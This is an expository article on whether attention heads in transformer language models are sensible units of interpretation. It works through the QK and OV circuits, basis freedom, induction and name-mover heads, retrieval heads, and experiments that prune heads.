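# Attention heads as units of interpretation: redundant heads, heads with several functions, and functions spread across heads

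## What an attention head computes and what would make it a unit

An attention head is one of several parts that run in parallel inside an attention layer of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most of the network processes each token's position separately. Only the attention layers move information between positions, so the prediction after "the capital of France is" can draw on the word "France".

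Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often explain a model head by head, reporting for example that one head copies names and another attends to the previous token. This assumes that a head is a sensible unit of explanation. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how language models recall facts, notes that single neurons are not the correct unit of study and asks whether heads might fail in the same way. Answering this requires an exact account of what a head computes and a standard for calling it a unit.

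### One layer, step by step

At each position the model keeps a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding (a learned list of numbers for that token), and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The base model in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, had $d = 512$. In large models, $d$ can reach the tens of thousands.

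An attention layer receives the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Each head has four learned matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, shrink a vector from $d$ numbers to a much smaller number $d_h$, often 64 or 128. The other, $W_O$, expands it back to $d$. To update position $i$, a head goes through these steps:

1. It turns the vectors into queries, keys and values: $q_i = W_Q x_i$, $k_j = W_K x_j$, $v_j = W_V x_j$.
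2. It computes an attention score for position $i$ and every position $j$ up to $i$, the dot product $s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j$.
3. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by means of the softmax function: $A_{ij} = \exp(s_{ij}/\sqrt{d_h}) \,/\, \sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il}/\sqrt{d_h})$. These weights are the attention pattern, and a head "attends to" the positions with large weights.
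4. It averages the values with those weights: $r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$.
5. It expands the average to $W_O r_i$, which the layer adds to the residual stream at position $i$.

The sums stop at $i$ so that the model cannot use the next token while it is being trained to predict it. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ keeps the scores in a moderate range. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, and training would stall.

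Their paper describes the last step a little differently: the layer joins the averages $r_i$ of all $H$ heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. The two descriptions agree. Cut the large matrix into one block per head, and the product becomes a sum:

$$\text{layer output at } i \;=\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_V^h\, x_j$$

Noam Shazeer's *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) already writes the layer as a sum over heads in its code, and Elhage and colleagues built their method on this sum. It makes it possible to study heads separately. Once the layer's input is fixed, no head's output depends on any other head in the layer, and the layer only adds the outputs together. But later layers apply nonlinear functions to the total, so the effects of two heads on the final prediction may not add up, even though their outputs do.

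### Two circuits, and a free choice of basis

Queries and keys only ever meet in a product, and so do the value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues therefore combine them:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The score is now $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, and the head's output is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$. $W_{QK}$ gives the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV}$ gives the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. Suppose we run one of the attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues analysed, record every attention pattern, and run the model again with those patterns held fixed. If we ignore normalization, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so all of a head's nonlinearity comes from computing its attention pattern.

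A neuron yields one number per token, while a head yields a weight for every pair of positions and a vector for every position. According to Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), whose *HeadVis* is a tool for browsing heads, this is part of the reason heads are harder to visualize than neurons.

One might hope to go smaller and read the single coordinates of a query or a key. In plain attention they have no meaning of their own. Take any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $M$, and replace $W_Q$ by $M W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $M^{-\top} W_K$. Then

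$$(M W_Q)^\top (M^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top M^\top M^{-\top} W_K = W_{QK}$$

The scores stay the same even though every query and key coordinate has changed. Similarly, replacing $W_V$ by $N W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O N^{-1}$ changes the value coordinates but leaves $W_{OV}$ unchanged.

Engineers sometimes rank heads by the size of the training gradient on their weights and delete the lowest-ranked. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) multiplied a head's query matrix by a constant and divided its key matrix by the same constant. This changes the gradients but none of the predictions, so gradient size can't be a measure of what a head does. Over 66 audits of text classifiers, the three top-ranked heads before and after rescaling typically shared only one head. In the most extreme of 14 pruning audits, the deletion lists for two versions of a sentiment classifier with identical predictions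 differed in four of 22 heads, and the pruned models scored 50.92% and 94.84%.

Many current models restrict this freedom by using rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The score becomes $x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K x_j$, where $R_{j-i}$ is a rotation, and a change of basis cancels only if it commutes with that rotation. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the only changes of basis still allowed are a rotation and a rescaling within each of $d_h/2$ planes. A pair of query coordinates is therefore meaningful in these models, since each pair rotates at its own speed, and there is in effect a separate $W_{QK}$ for each distance between tokens. RoPE does not restrict changes of basis for values and outputs.

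### A worked example

Take the three tokens "old", "blue", "door", with residual vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and a layer with two heads of width 1. Queries, keys and values are then single numbers, and the $\sqrt{d_h}$ drops out. Both heads have $W_Q = (0,0,1)$, so the query at "door" is 1. Head A has $W_K = (1.1, 0, 0)$ and $W_V = (5,0,0)$; head B has $W_K = (0, 1.1, 0)$ and $W_V = (0,5,0)$. At the position of "door":

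| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for old, blue, door | 1.1, 0, 0 | 0, 1.1, 0 |
| Attention pattern | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
| Values | 5, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 0 |
| Weighted average | 3 | 3 |
| $W_O$ | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| Output | (3, 0, 3) | (0, 3, −3) |

(The attention weights are round numbers, 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, because $e^{1.1}$ is very nearly 3.) The layer adds $(3,0,3) + (0,3,-3) = (3,3,0)$, so the residual stream at "door" becomes $(3,3,1)$ and now carries both adjectives.

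Head A's $W_{QK}$ has a single nonzero entry, 1.1, which is the score for a "door" query and an "old" key. Doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ changes the query from 1 to 2 and the key from 1.1 to 0.55, but the score is still 1.1.

Head A raises the third coordinate by 3 and head B lowers it by 3, so the layer leaves it unchanged. Someone who studied only head A would report an effect that the layer does not have.

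### Three tests for a unit

To count as a unit, a head would have to pass three tests. It passes the one-function test if a single description covers what it does on all text, not only on the examples a researcher chose. It passes the no-duplicate test if nothing else in its layer does the same thing. It passes the stand-alone test if we can work out its effect without knowing what the other heads are doing. Head A fails the stand-alone test because of the third coordinate.

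The tests a head must pass depend on how it is used. A label such as "this head copies names" requires the head to have only one function. Removing a behaviour from a model by deleting a head also requires that no other head does the same thing. Explaining a model one head at a time requires that each head can be understood on its own.

The architecture guarantees none of this, partly because of how designers choose the number of heads. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because averaging within a single head gets in the way of attending to different kinds of information at once, but they chose the head size to keep total computation about the same. Their 8 heads of width 64 together need about as much computation as one head of width 512. When they varied the number of heads while holding computation constant, the BLEU score for translation was 24.9 with one head, 25.5 with 4, 25.8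 with both 8 and 16, and 25.4 with 32. If language required a definite number of attention functions, one per head, it would be odd for 8 wide heads and 16 narrow ones to do equally well. Even the gain over a single head is hard to interpret. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, points out that the free choice of basis makes half the parameters of a single full-width head redundant but only a fraction $1/(2H)$ with $H$ heads, so several heads may do better partly because fewer of their parameters are redundant.

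How much a single head can compute depends heavily on what processes its output. According to *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026), a head with enough width or numerical precision can approximate essentially any function if a neural network follows it. If only a linear classifier follows it, a single head cannot compute whether exactly one of two bits is on.

Training doesn't guarantee this either, because the rest of the network receives only the sum of the heads' outputs. If head A had the output matrix $(1,0,0)$ and head B had $(0,1,0)$, the layer would still add $(3,3,0)$ at "door". If the training loss depends only on that position, it is the same for this separated pair of heads as for the entangled pair.

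A serious objection to this is that the two pairs differ elsewhere. At "old", where each head can attend only to that token itself, the entangled pair adds $(5,0,5)$ and the tidy pair adds $(5,0,0)$. Tran and colleagues cite a general theorem that if two attention layers compute the same function on every possible input, then, barring special cases, they have the same heads up to their order and the choice of basis inside each. They extend this theorem to models with RoPE. (One special case is two heads with the same $W_{QK}$. They have the same pattern, so only the sum of their $W_{OV}$ matrices matters.) The division of a finished layer into heads is therefore not arbitrary. But the theorem covers all inputs, including vectors that no text would produce, whereas training constrains the layer only through the final predictions on a limited set of texts. The theorem also doesn't establish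 what a head does, and a well-defined head can still do four unrelated things.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) examines the question in models for which the correct computation is known. The models learned artificial sequences generated by several independent hidden processes, so predicting them well requires a separate update for each process. Theory determines only the heads' combined contribution to each update. A head could specialize in one process, share a process with other heads, or contribute to several, depending on the data, the number of heads and the course of training. Because the models are small and the data synthetic, the result shows that these arrangements are possible, but not how common they are in language models.

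### When heads share keys and values

So far each head has had its own four matrices, but in many models heads now share some of them to save time. When a model writes text, it must load the keys and values of all earlier tokens from memory for every new token, and this loading often limits its speed. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed grouped-query attention, which divides the query heads into groups that each share one key matrix and one value matrix. The older multi-query attention puts all heads in a single group.

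T5 XXL, a finished model, was converted to grouped-query attention by averaging the key and value matrices within each group and then training it for another 5% of its original pre-training steps. The original model took 1.51 seconds per sample and averaged 47.2 over summarization, translation and question-answering tasks. The converted model with 8 groups took 0.28 seconds and averaged 47.1. The model could therefore lose most of its separate keys and values with almost no drop in its average score on these tasks. However, the heads may have changed roles during the extra training, and nobody checked whether each kept its earlier one. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) treats grouped-query attention as part of the modern Llama-style design, together with RoPE.

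"A head" in such a model normally means a query head, which has its own $W_Q$ and block of $W_O$ but uses the group's $W_K$ and $W_V$. It still has its own attention pattern and its own term in the sum, so everything above about separate outputs applies. But the heads in a group are less independent, because they all select positions by the same keys and read the same values. They can differ only in what they match against those keys and in where they write the result. They also share the free choice of basis, so *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses this freedom to compress models, has to apply one rotation to the values of a whole group. Removing a query head's output still removes only that head's term from the sum, but changing a key or value matrix affects every head that shares it.

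Multi-head latent attention computes the keys and values of all heads from one shared, compressed vector per position. In a model of this kind, *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) finds a single layer that contains the induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and suggests that the shared vector is the reason they are together. If this hypothesis is right, a design choice made to save memory helps determine which heads a model has.

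### Ablation, features and sparse autoencoders

Researchers measure what a head contributes by ablation, which means replacing the head's output and seeing what changes. The replacement may be zero, the head's average output over many texts, or its output on some other text. In the example, setting head A's output to zero changes the layer's output from $(3,3,0)$ to $(0,3,-3)$. The first coordinate loses the 3 that head A contributed, and the third drops from 0 to −3 because head A no longer cancels head B's contribution. An ablation therefore measures a head's effect given everything else in the model, which is not quite what the stand-alone test checks.

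Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, describes the usual evidence for giving a component a role. Removing the component damages a behaviour, a linear readout can recover the relevant information from its activations (the numbers it produces), and restoring those activations repairs the damage. This evidence concerns only one behaviour, so a head could meet all three conditions and still do something unrelated on other text.

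One can also interpret directions in activation space instead of heads. A feature is a direction that stands for one property of the input or of the coming output, such as "this word is plural". If several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its strength. There can be more features than dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely present, it stored more than two, along directions that were not at right angles, which caused some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues call this way of storing features superposition. Attention superposition is the related hypothesis that a layer performs more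 distinct attention computations than it has heads.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling such features apart. It is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. Given an activation vector $a$, it computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and $f$ has many more entries than $a$. In its basic form, training minimizes $\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_m f_m$: the copy $\hat a$ should be close to the original, and few entries of $f$ should be active. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ then serves as one entry in a dictionary of candidate features. The average number of active entries is called L0, and a larger $\lambda$ lowers it at the price of a worse copy. Nothing in this objective mentions heads. When Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress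 on Attention*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of whole attention layers, the features they found had no fixed assignment to heads, and which heads contributed to a feature varied from one prompt to the next.

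## Heads with one identifiable function

Some heads come close to having a single function. The best-documented ones are in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each that OpenAI released in 2019, but researchers have found similar heads in much larger models. Researchers usually base a label such as "this head copies names" on where the head attends, how it directly affects the output, and what changes when its activations are replaced with those from a different prompt.

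### How researchers assign a function

Attention is the easiest property of a head to check. A researcher can average the head's attention weight from one position to another, such as from the end of a sentence to an earlier name, over many prompts. A high average shows where the head reads from, but not what it writes.

A head's output affects the logits, the scores (one per vocabulary token) that the model turns into probabilities at the end. Apart from a final normalization, the logit of a token $t$ is the dot product $u_t \cdot x$, where $x$ is the final residual stream and $u_t$ is a learned vector for that token. The head's output $o_h$ is one of the terms summed in $x$, so it contributes $u_t \cdot o_h$ to the logit. This is the head's direct effect on the token, which excludes its effects through later layers.

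Neither measurement shows whether the model depends on the head. As Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, point out, a head may attend strongly to a token while later layers override its contribution. Activation patching, the form of ablation that swaps in the head's output from another text, tests for dependence. Take two prompts with different answers, and a score $m$, usually the logit of the first prompt's answer minus the logit of a wrong one. If $m_{\text{patched}}$ is the score on the first prompt after the swap, the head's effect is

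$$\frac{m_{\text{first}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{first}} - m_{\text{second}}}$$

If $m$ is 4 on the first prompt, 0 on the second and 3 after the swap, the effect is one quarter. Path patching restricts the swap to one route through the model, so the replaced output reaches only a chosen later component, such as one head's queries. Researchers can use this to work out which heads feed into which others.

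### The induction circuit

The standard example of a head function takes two heads working in sequence. Suppose a text contains the name "Kofi Mensah" (one token for each word) and later the word "Kofi" again. An induction head makes "Mensah" more likely as the next token, as follows:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "Mensah" attends one position back. It adds to the residual stream at "Mensah" the information that the preceding token was "Kofi".
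2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Kofi". Its key at "Mensah" carries the information from step 1, so query and key match and the attention score is high.
3. The induction head therefore attends to "Mensah", and its OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token it attends to.

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, and step 2 explains why. In a one-layer model, the key at "Mensah" depends only on that token and its position, so it cannot contain information about "Kofi". A head in such a model can learn only fixed associations, such as an earlier A making C more likely after B.

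The mechanism does not depend on which tokens repeat, so researchers can test it with random tokens, where familiar phrases can't help the model. They give the model a random string twice in a row and measure how strongly a head attends from each token in the second copy to the position just after that token's first occurrence. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports scores of 0.93, 0.92 and 0.90 out of 1 for heads L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10 in GPT-2 small (layer and head number, counting from 0). The score measures only attention, so step 3 needs a separate check.

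### Twenty-six heads for one task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied the same approach to a whole task. The task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

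Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names. Only a few heads mattered much. L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 favoured "Mary", while L10H7 and L11H10 worked against her. Path patching into the queries of the three favourable heads then turned up four more heads that steer their attention, and further rounds brought the total to 26 heads in seven classes:

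| Class | Acts at | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | word after first "John" | first "John" | information that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction heads | second "John" | word after first "John" | same signal, by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | end of prompt | second "John" | lower attention to "John" in the name movers |
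| Name movers | end of prompt | "Mary" | higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | end of prompt | "Mary" | lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | end of prompt | "Mary" | copying of "Mary", mainly when the name movers are missing |

In effect the circuit finds the names, discounts the repeated one and outputs the other.

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. Their attention to "Mary" averaged 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples). To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual vector of a name early in the model, multiplied it by the head's $W_{OV}$ and computed the resulting logits, as if the head had attended only to that name. For all three name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than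 20% for an average head. This test bypasses the head's attention pattern, so it does not depend on the sentence having the right structure, but it covers only names.

The evidence for the circuit as a whole is weaker. Wang and colleagues tested whether it performs the task as well as the full model, whether it includes everything the model uses, and whether every head in it is needed. It did better than a simpler circuit on these criteria but failed the hardest tests. It also leaves out the MLP layers, which process each position separately, but the model could no longer do the task when Wang and colleagues removed all of them except the first.

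The induction heads are hard to classify under the one-function test. They attend exactly as they do on repeated random strings, but here later heads use their output to detect that "John" is repeated rather than to predict the next word. The same description of where a head attends can therefore apply across tasks in which the head serves different purposes.

### Labels that needed widening

L10H7 lowers the probability of the right answer, which is odd for a head in a trained model. Wang and colleagues guessed that it helps the model hedge, reducing the loss from confident mistakes during training. Its OV circuit is as specific as a name mover's. With the sign of $W_{OV}$ reversed, L10H7 and the other negative name mover copy names 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

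McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on ordinary text and found that its behavior isn't specific to names. If earlier layers already predict a token, and that token has appeared earlier in the text, the head attends to it and lowers its logit. When they removed everything from the head's output except copy suppression, what remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for treating the head as a unit, because it comes from general text and measures how much of the head's effect the label explains. Almost a quarter of the effect is still unexplained, though, and researchers chose this head because its function looked unusually clear.

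The definition of induction also had to be broadened, but in a different way. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, that attends from the word "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". Literal induction can't explain this, because "gleam" had not occurred before. They broke the attention score down into pairs of features, each with one feature on the query side and one on the key side. In a literal induction head, the pair that contributes most would be "the current token is X" and "this token follows X". In this head, it was an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head matches on rhyme.

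The leading term of the OV circuit mapped "the current token is a line break" to "output a line break", just as in a literal induction head, so the fuzziness is entirely in the QK circuit. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, corresponding positions in two lists, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Literal induction heads tend to be in early layers and fuzzy ones in middle layers. An induction score based only on repeated tokens misses much of the fuzzy group and therefore underestimates the number of induction heads in the middle layers.

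The one-function description "copies what followed the last match" fits the rhyme head only if matches between features count, and those features come from a separately trained dictionary, not from the head.

### Retrieval and reasoning skills

In 2024 Wu and colleagues described retrieval heads, which copy tokens across thousands of tokens in long documents. They found these heads by hiding a sentence (the "needle") in a long text and asking a question that only this sentence answers. A head gets a point each time the token it attends to most is in the needle and matches the token the model is generating. Its retrieval score is the number of points divided by the number of tokens in the needle.

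Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, ran this test in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. Of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Meta, 183 counted as retrieval heads in at least one language. Of these, 84 (45.9%) counted in all five languages and 22 in only one. The overlap suggests that many of these heads do not depend on one language's vocabulary. But a head needs an average score of only 0.01 to count, so a head that tracks one in every hundred needle tokens qualifies.

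Patel and colleagues also looked for heads that attend to an English word while the model writes its equivalent in another language. They call these retrieval-transition heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, only two of the top 15 retrieval-transition heads for German were also among the top 15 retrieval heads for German. Disabling the top 25 retrieval-transition heads in Llama lowered its average accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks by 37.3 points, compared with 19.5 points for the top 25 retrieval heads. However, each question in these benchmarks was in the same language as its answer, so nothing had to be translated. One explanation is that the model works internally in something close to English and needs these heads to switch to the language of the answer. But that doesn't obviously explain why accuracy on one benchmark's English questions also fell, from 43.6% to 11.4%, so the heads may do something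 broader than switch languages.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, linked heads to reasoning skills. They had several models answer short questions, each tagged with one of eight skills such as retrieval, mathematical calculation or inference. They then trained a classifier to predict the skill from the heads' outputs, and scored each head by its contribution to the classifier's decision. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fewer than 7% of heads scored above 0.001.

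That figure is less informative than it looks because it depends on the cut-off, and Ma and colleagues use several. With a threshold of 0.01, inference has the fewest heads of any skill (3.42%). When they instead cut each skill's ranking where the scores level off, inference has 139 heads and mathematics only 59. A high score also means only that a head's output differs between skills, not that the head performs one of them.

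Ma and colleagues' interventions are better evidence. When they suppressed the retrieval heads in Llama, only 8.2% of its answers to retrieval questions stayed close to the originals, compared with 84.7% when they suppressed the same number of random heads. The labels fit less well for recalling knowledge. Suppressing the recall heads left 38.4% of those answers close to the originals, and suppressing the retrieval heads left even fewer, 33.3%, although a second measure of similarity reversed that order. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed one function per head and that heads may have several.

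### Building on the differences

If only a few heads retrieve information from far back in a text, the others might not need full attention. Full attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention compresses the earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size, which makes it much faster on long texts but worse at recovering exact details. HydraHead, a design from Alibaba, keeps full attention for selected heads and converts the rest to linear attention.

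To select them, Tan and colleagues patched every head in Qwen3-1.7B on five needle tests, with eight pairs of prompts per test. Only 29 of the 448 heads had an effect of at least 0.01 on average, while 407 stayed below 0.005. The critical heads were spread out, and ten layers contained both critical and replaceable heads. Tan and colleagues then kept full attention in a quarter of all heads, chosen in five different ways, and retrained each hybrid. Accuracy at finding a single needle was:

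| How they chose the full-attention heads | 16K–32K tokens | 64K–256K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same heads in every layer | 85.6% | 62.6% |
| At random within each layer | 87.1% | 65.3% |
| At random across the model | 59.4% | 33.0% |
| By patching, within each layer | 91.1% | 65.2% |
| By patching, across the model | 98.7% | 81.7% |

Choosing heads by patching across the model clearly works best, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the head is the right level for mixing the two mechanisms. But in the middle of the table, where every layer gets its share of full attention, patching beats random choice by only 4 points on the shorter texts and not at all on the longer ones, so much of the advantage must come from knowing which layers need more full attention. Tan and colleagues also chose the heads with the same kind of tests they used to score the result. HydraHead is good evidence that retrieval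 depends on some heads more than others, but its results could hold even if no head had just one function.

### Heads that follow from token type

Adler and colleagues took a different approach, which needs no task at all. For each head they measured, over a large sample of web text, the average attention $W_{st}$ that a token of type $s$ pays to a token of type $t$ when one is present. (A type is an entry in the vocabulary, such as "October".) If a new text contains each type at most once, the predicted attention is

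$$\hat A_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} W_{st'}}$$

where the sum runs over the types in the text. The prediction takes no account of word order or of anything else in the context. Combined with the average value vector of each type, it yields a predicted output, and Adler and colleagues ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by how far their real output departs from it.

In four duplicate-token heads, three of them from the circuit of Wang and colleagues, tokens attend to tokens of their own type. This attention is "entirely type-predictable", with almost no departure from what the token types predict. For these heads, a label from a narrow task also holds on ordinary text, at least for the 1,000 most frequent types, which make up about two thirds of that text.

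Four previous-token heads also ranked near the bottom, partly because the ranking averages each head's output over many texts before comparing it with the prediction. In any single text, such a head puts its attention on one position, which token types alone can't predict, but averaging cancels these errors.

At the other end, the twenty heads with the largest departures include three induction heads and five name movers, two of them backups. This makes sense for the induction heads, because what they attend to depends on what came earlier in the particular text. Adler and colleagues suggest that, in general, early heads apply the same rule everywhere and later heads use the results to look something up. They could find no convincing function for two other heads in the top twenty, L0H11 and L6H2, even though GPT-2 small is one of the most closely studied language models.

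### Narrow prompts

The main weakness of most of these labels is that they are based on a narrow range of text. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, and Patel and colleagues used three needles, translated into each language. Luger and colleagues report that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour across ordinary text.

L9H9 is a name mover in the indirect-object circuit. García-Carrasco and colleagues (2024), working on another task, labelled it a letter mover, and it has an induction score of 0.45 on repeated random strings. These may be three functions, or one broader kind of copying that each test detected in a different form. More examples of the indirect-object task cannot settle which. That would require a study like the one of L10H7, which used ordinary text and measured how much of the head's effect the proposed function left unexplained.

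## Experiments that remove heads

Studies of head functions usually start with a behaviour and look for the heads that produce it. In pruning experiments, researchers instead start by removing heads, sometimes most of them, and then check how well the model still performs. If performance barely drops, either the removed heads contributed little to the task or other parts of the model can compensate for their loss.

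How many heads researchers can remove depends heavily on whether they remove one head at a time, remove many from a trained model, or remove many while the rest of the model retrains.

The two 2019 studies that established the method used translation models. These have an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Both parts use self-attention, the kind described so far, though a word in the encoder can also attend to later words. The decoder also uses cross-attention to read from the encoder.

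### Ranking heads by gradient

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig multiplied each head's output $o_h$ by a mask $\xi_h$, set to 1 to keep the head and 0 to remove it. They first removed one head at a time from a large English–French translation model with 16 heads in each attention layer. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. Only eight of the 96 encoder heads changed the score significantly when removed, and removing four of those eight raised it.

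They then cut one layer at a time down to its best head and left the other layers intact. In BERT, an encoder-only model that Google released in 2018, this made no significant difference in any of the 12 layers when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most layers of the translation model could also be cut to one head without much loss, but doing this to the last cross-attention layer lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

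To remove heads from the whole model at once, Michel and colleagues ranked them:

1. With all masks at 1, compute the loss $\mathcal{L}(x)$ on each text $x$ and its derivative with respect to every mask.
2. Average the absolute values to get the head's importance score:
$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| o_h^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial o_h} \right|$$
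3. Normalize the scores within each layer.
4. Remove the 10% of heads with the lowest scores, then the next 10%, and so on, measuring performance each time.

The derivative gives a first-order estimate of how removing a head would change the loss, since $\mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 0) - \mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 1) \approx -\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial \xi_h$. One forward and one backward pass compute the derivatives for every head. Taking absolute values prevents texts on which a head helps from cancelling those on which it hurts. The score also avoids the problem Kim found with weight gradients, because a change of basis inside a head leaves its output, and therefore $I_h$, unchanged. But each derivative is computed with all other heads in place. If two heads do the same job, both may score low, even though only one of them can be removed without harming the model.

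Without retraining, about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's could be removed before performance dropped noticeably, and beyond that it fell sharply. The translation model was most sensitive to the loss of cross-attention heads. Removing more than 60% of them ruined the translations, whereas the model still scored around 30 BLEU when either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention kept only 20% of its heads.

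Michel and colleagues also pruned a smaller translation model at different stages of training. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads were about equally important. From epoch 10 on, the model kept 85–90% of its BLEU score with up to 40% of its heads removed. The differences in importance between heads therefore develop during training.

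### Learning which heads to close

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let training choose the heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ and wanted to penalize the number of open gates, known as an $L_0$ penalty. That number changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore made each gate random:

$$g_h = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ s_h(1 + 2\epsilon) - \epsilon)\big)$$

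Here $s_h$ is a random number between 0 and 1 whose distribution has a learned parameter. Stretching the range slightly and clipping it again gives the gate a real chance of being exactly 0 or exactly 1. The probability of an open gate varies smoothly with the learned parameter, so training can minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more of them. Voita and colleagues started from a trained model and trained the gates together with the weights. After this training, almost every gate was nearly always open or nearly always closed, so they could fix it at 1 or 0.

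On English–Russian news translation, removing 38 of 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by 0.15. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, removing 44 of 48 lowered it by 0.25. The decoder's weights were frozen in these experiments so that the decoder could not take over the functions of the removed heads. With gates on all three kinds of attention in the news model, removing 86 of 144 heads lowered BLEU by 0.24, leaving 12 heads in the encoder, 21 in the decoder's self-attention and 25 in cross-attention.

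Before pruning, Voita and colleagues labelled three kinds of encoder head: positional heads, which attend to a neighbouring word; syntactic heads, which link words such as a verb and its object; and a head in the first layer that attends to the rarest words in the sentence. The subtitle model still had all these functions when only 17 encoder heads remained. With fewer heads, some positional heads began to track syntax as well. The experiment therefore shows which functions the model needs, but a surviving head may do more than it did before pruning.

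### Readable heads that a model can lose

Voita and colleagues concluded that the specialized, interpretable heads are the important ones. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) used the same gates in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* and got a less clear result. They applied the gates to the 32 encoder heads and 32 cross-attention heads of a model that summarized news articles. Removing 34 of these 64 heads (20 encoder and 14 cross-attention) lowered ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, only from 38.76 to 38.67.

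One of the removed heads attended to place names. Its function is easy to interpret and sounds useful for summarizing news, but the model did not need the head. An otherwise identical model with a different random starting point had no such head. The positional heads were all kept and made up almost half of the remaining heads, so not all interpretable heads are dispensable.

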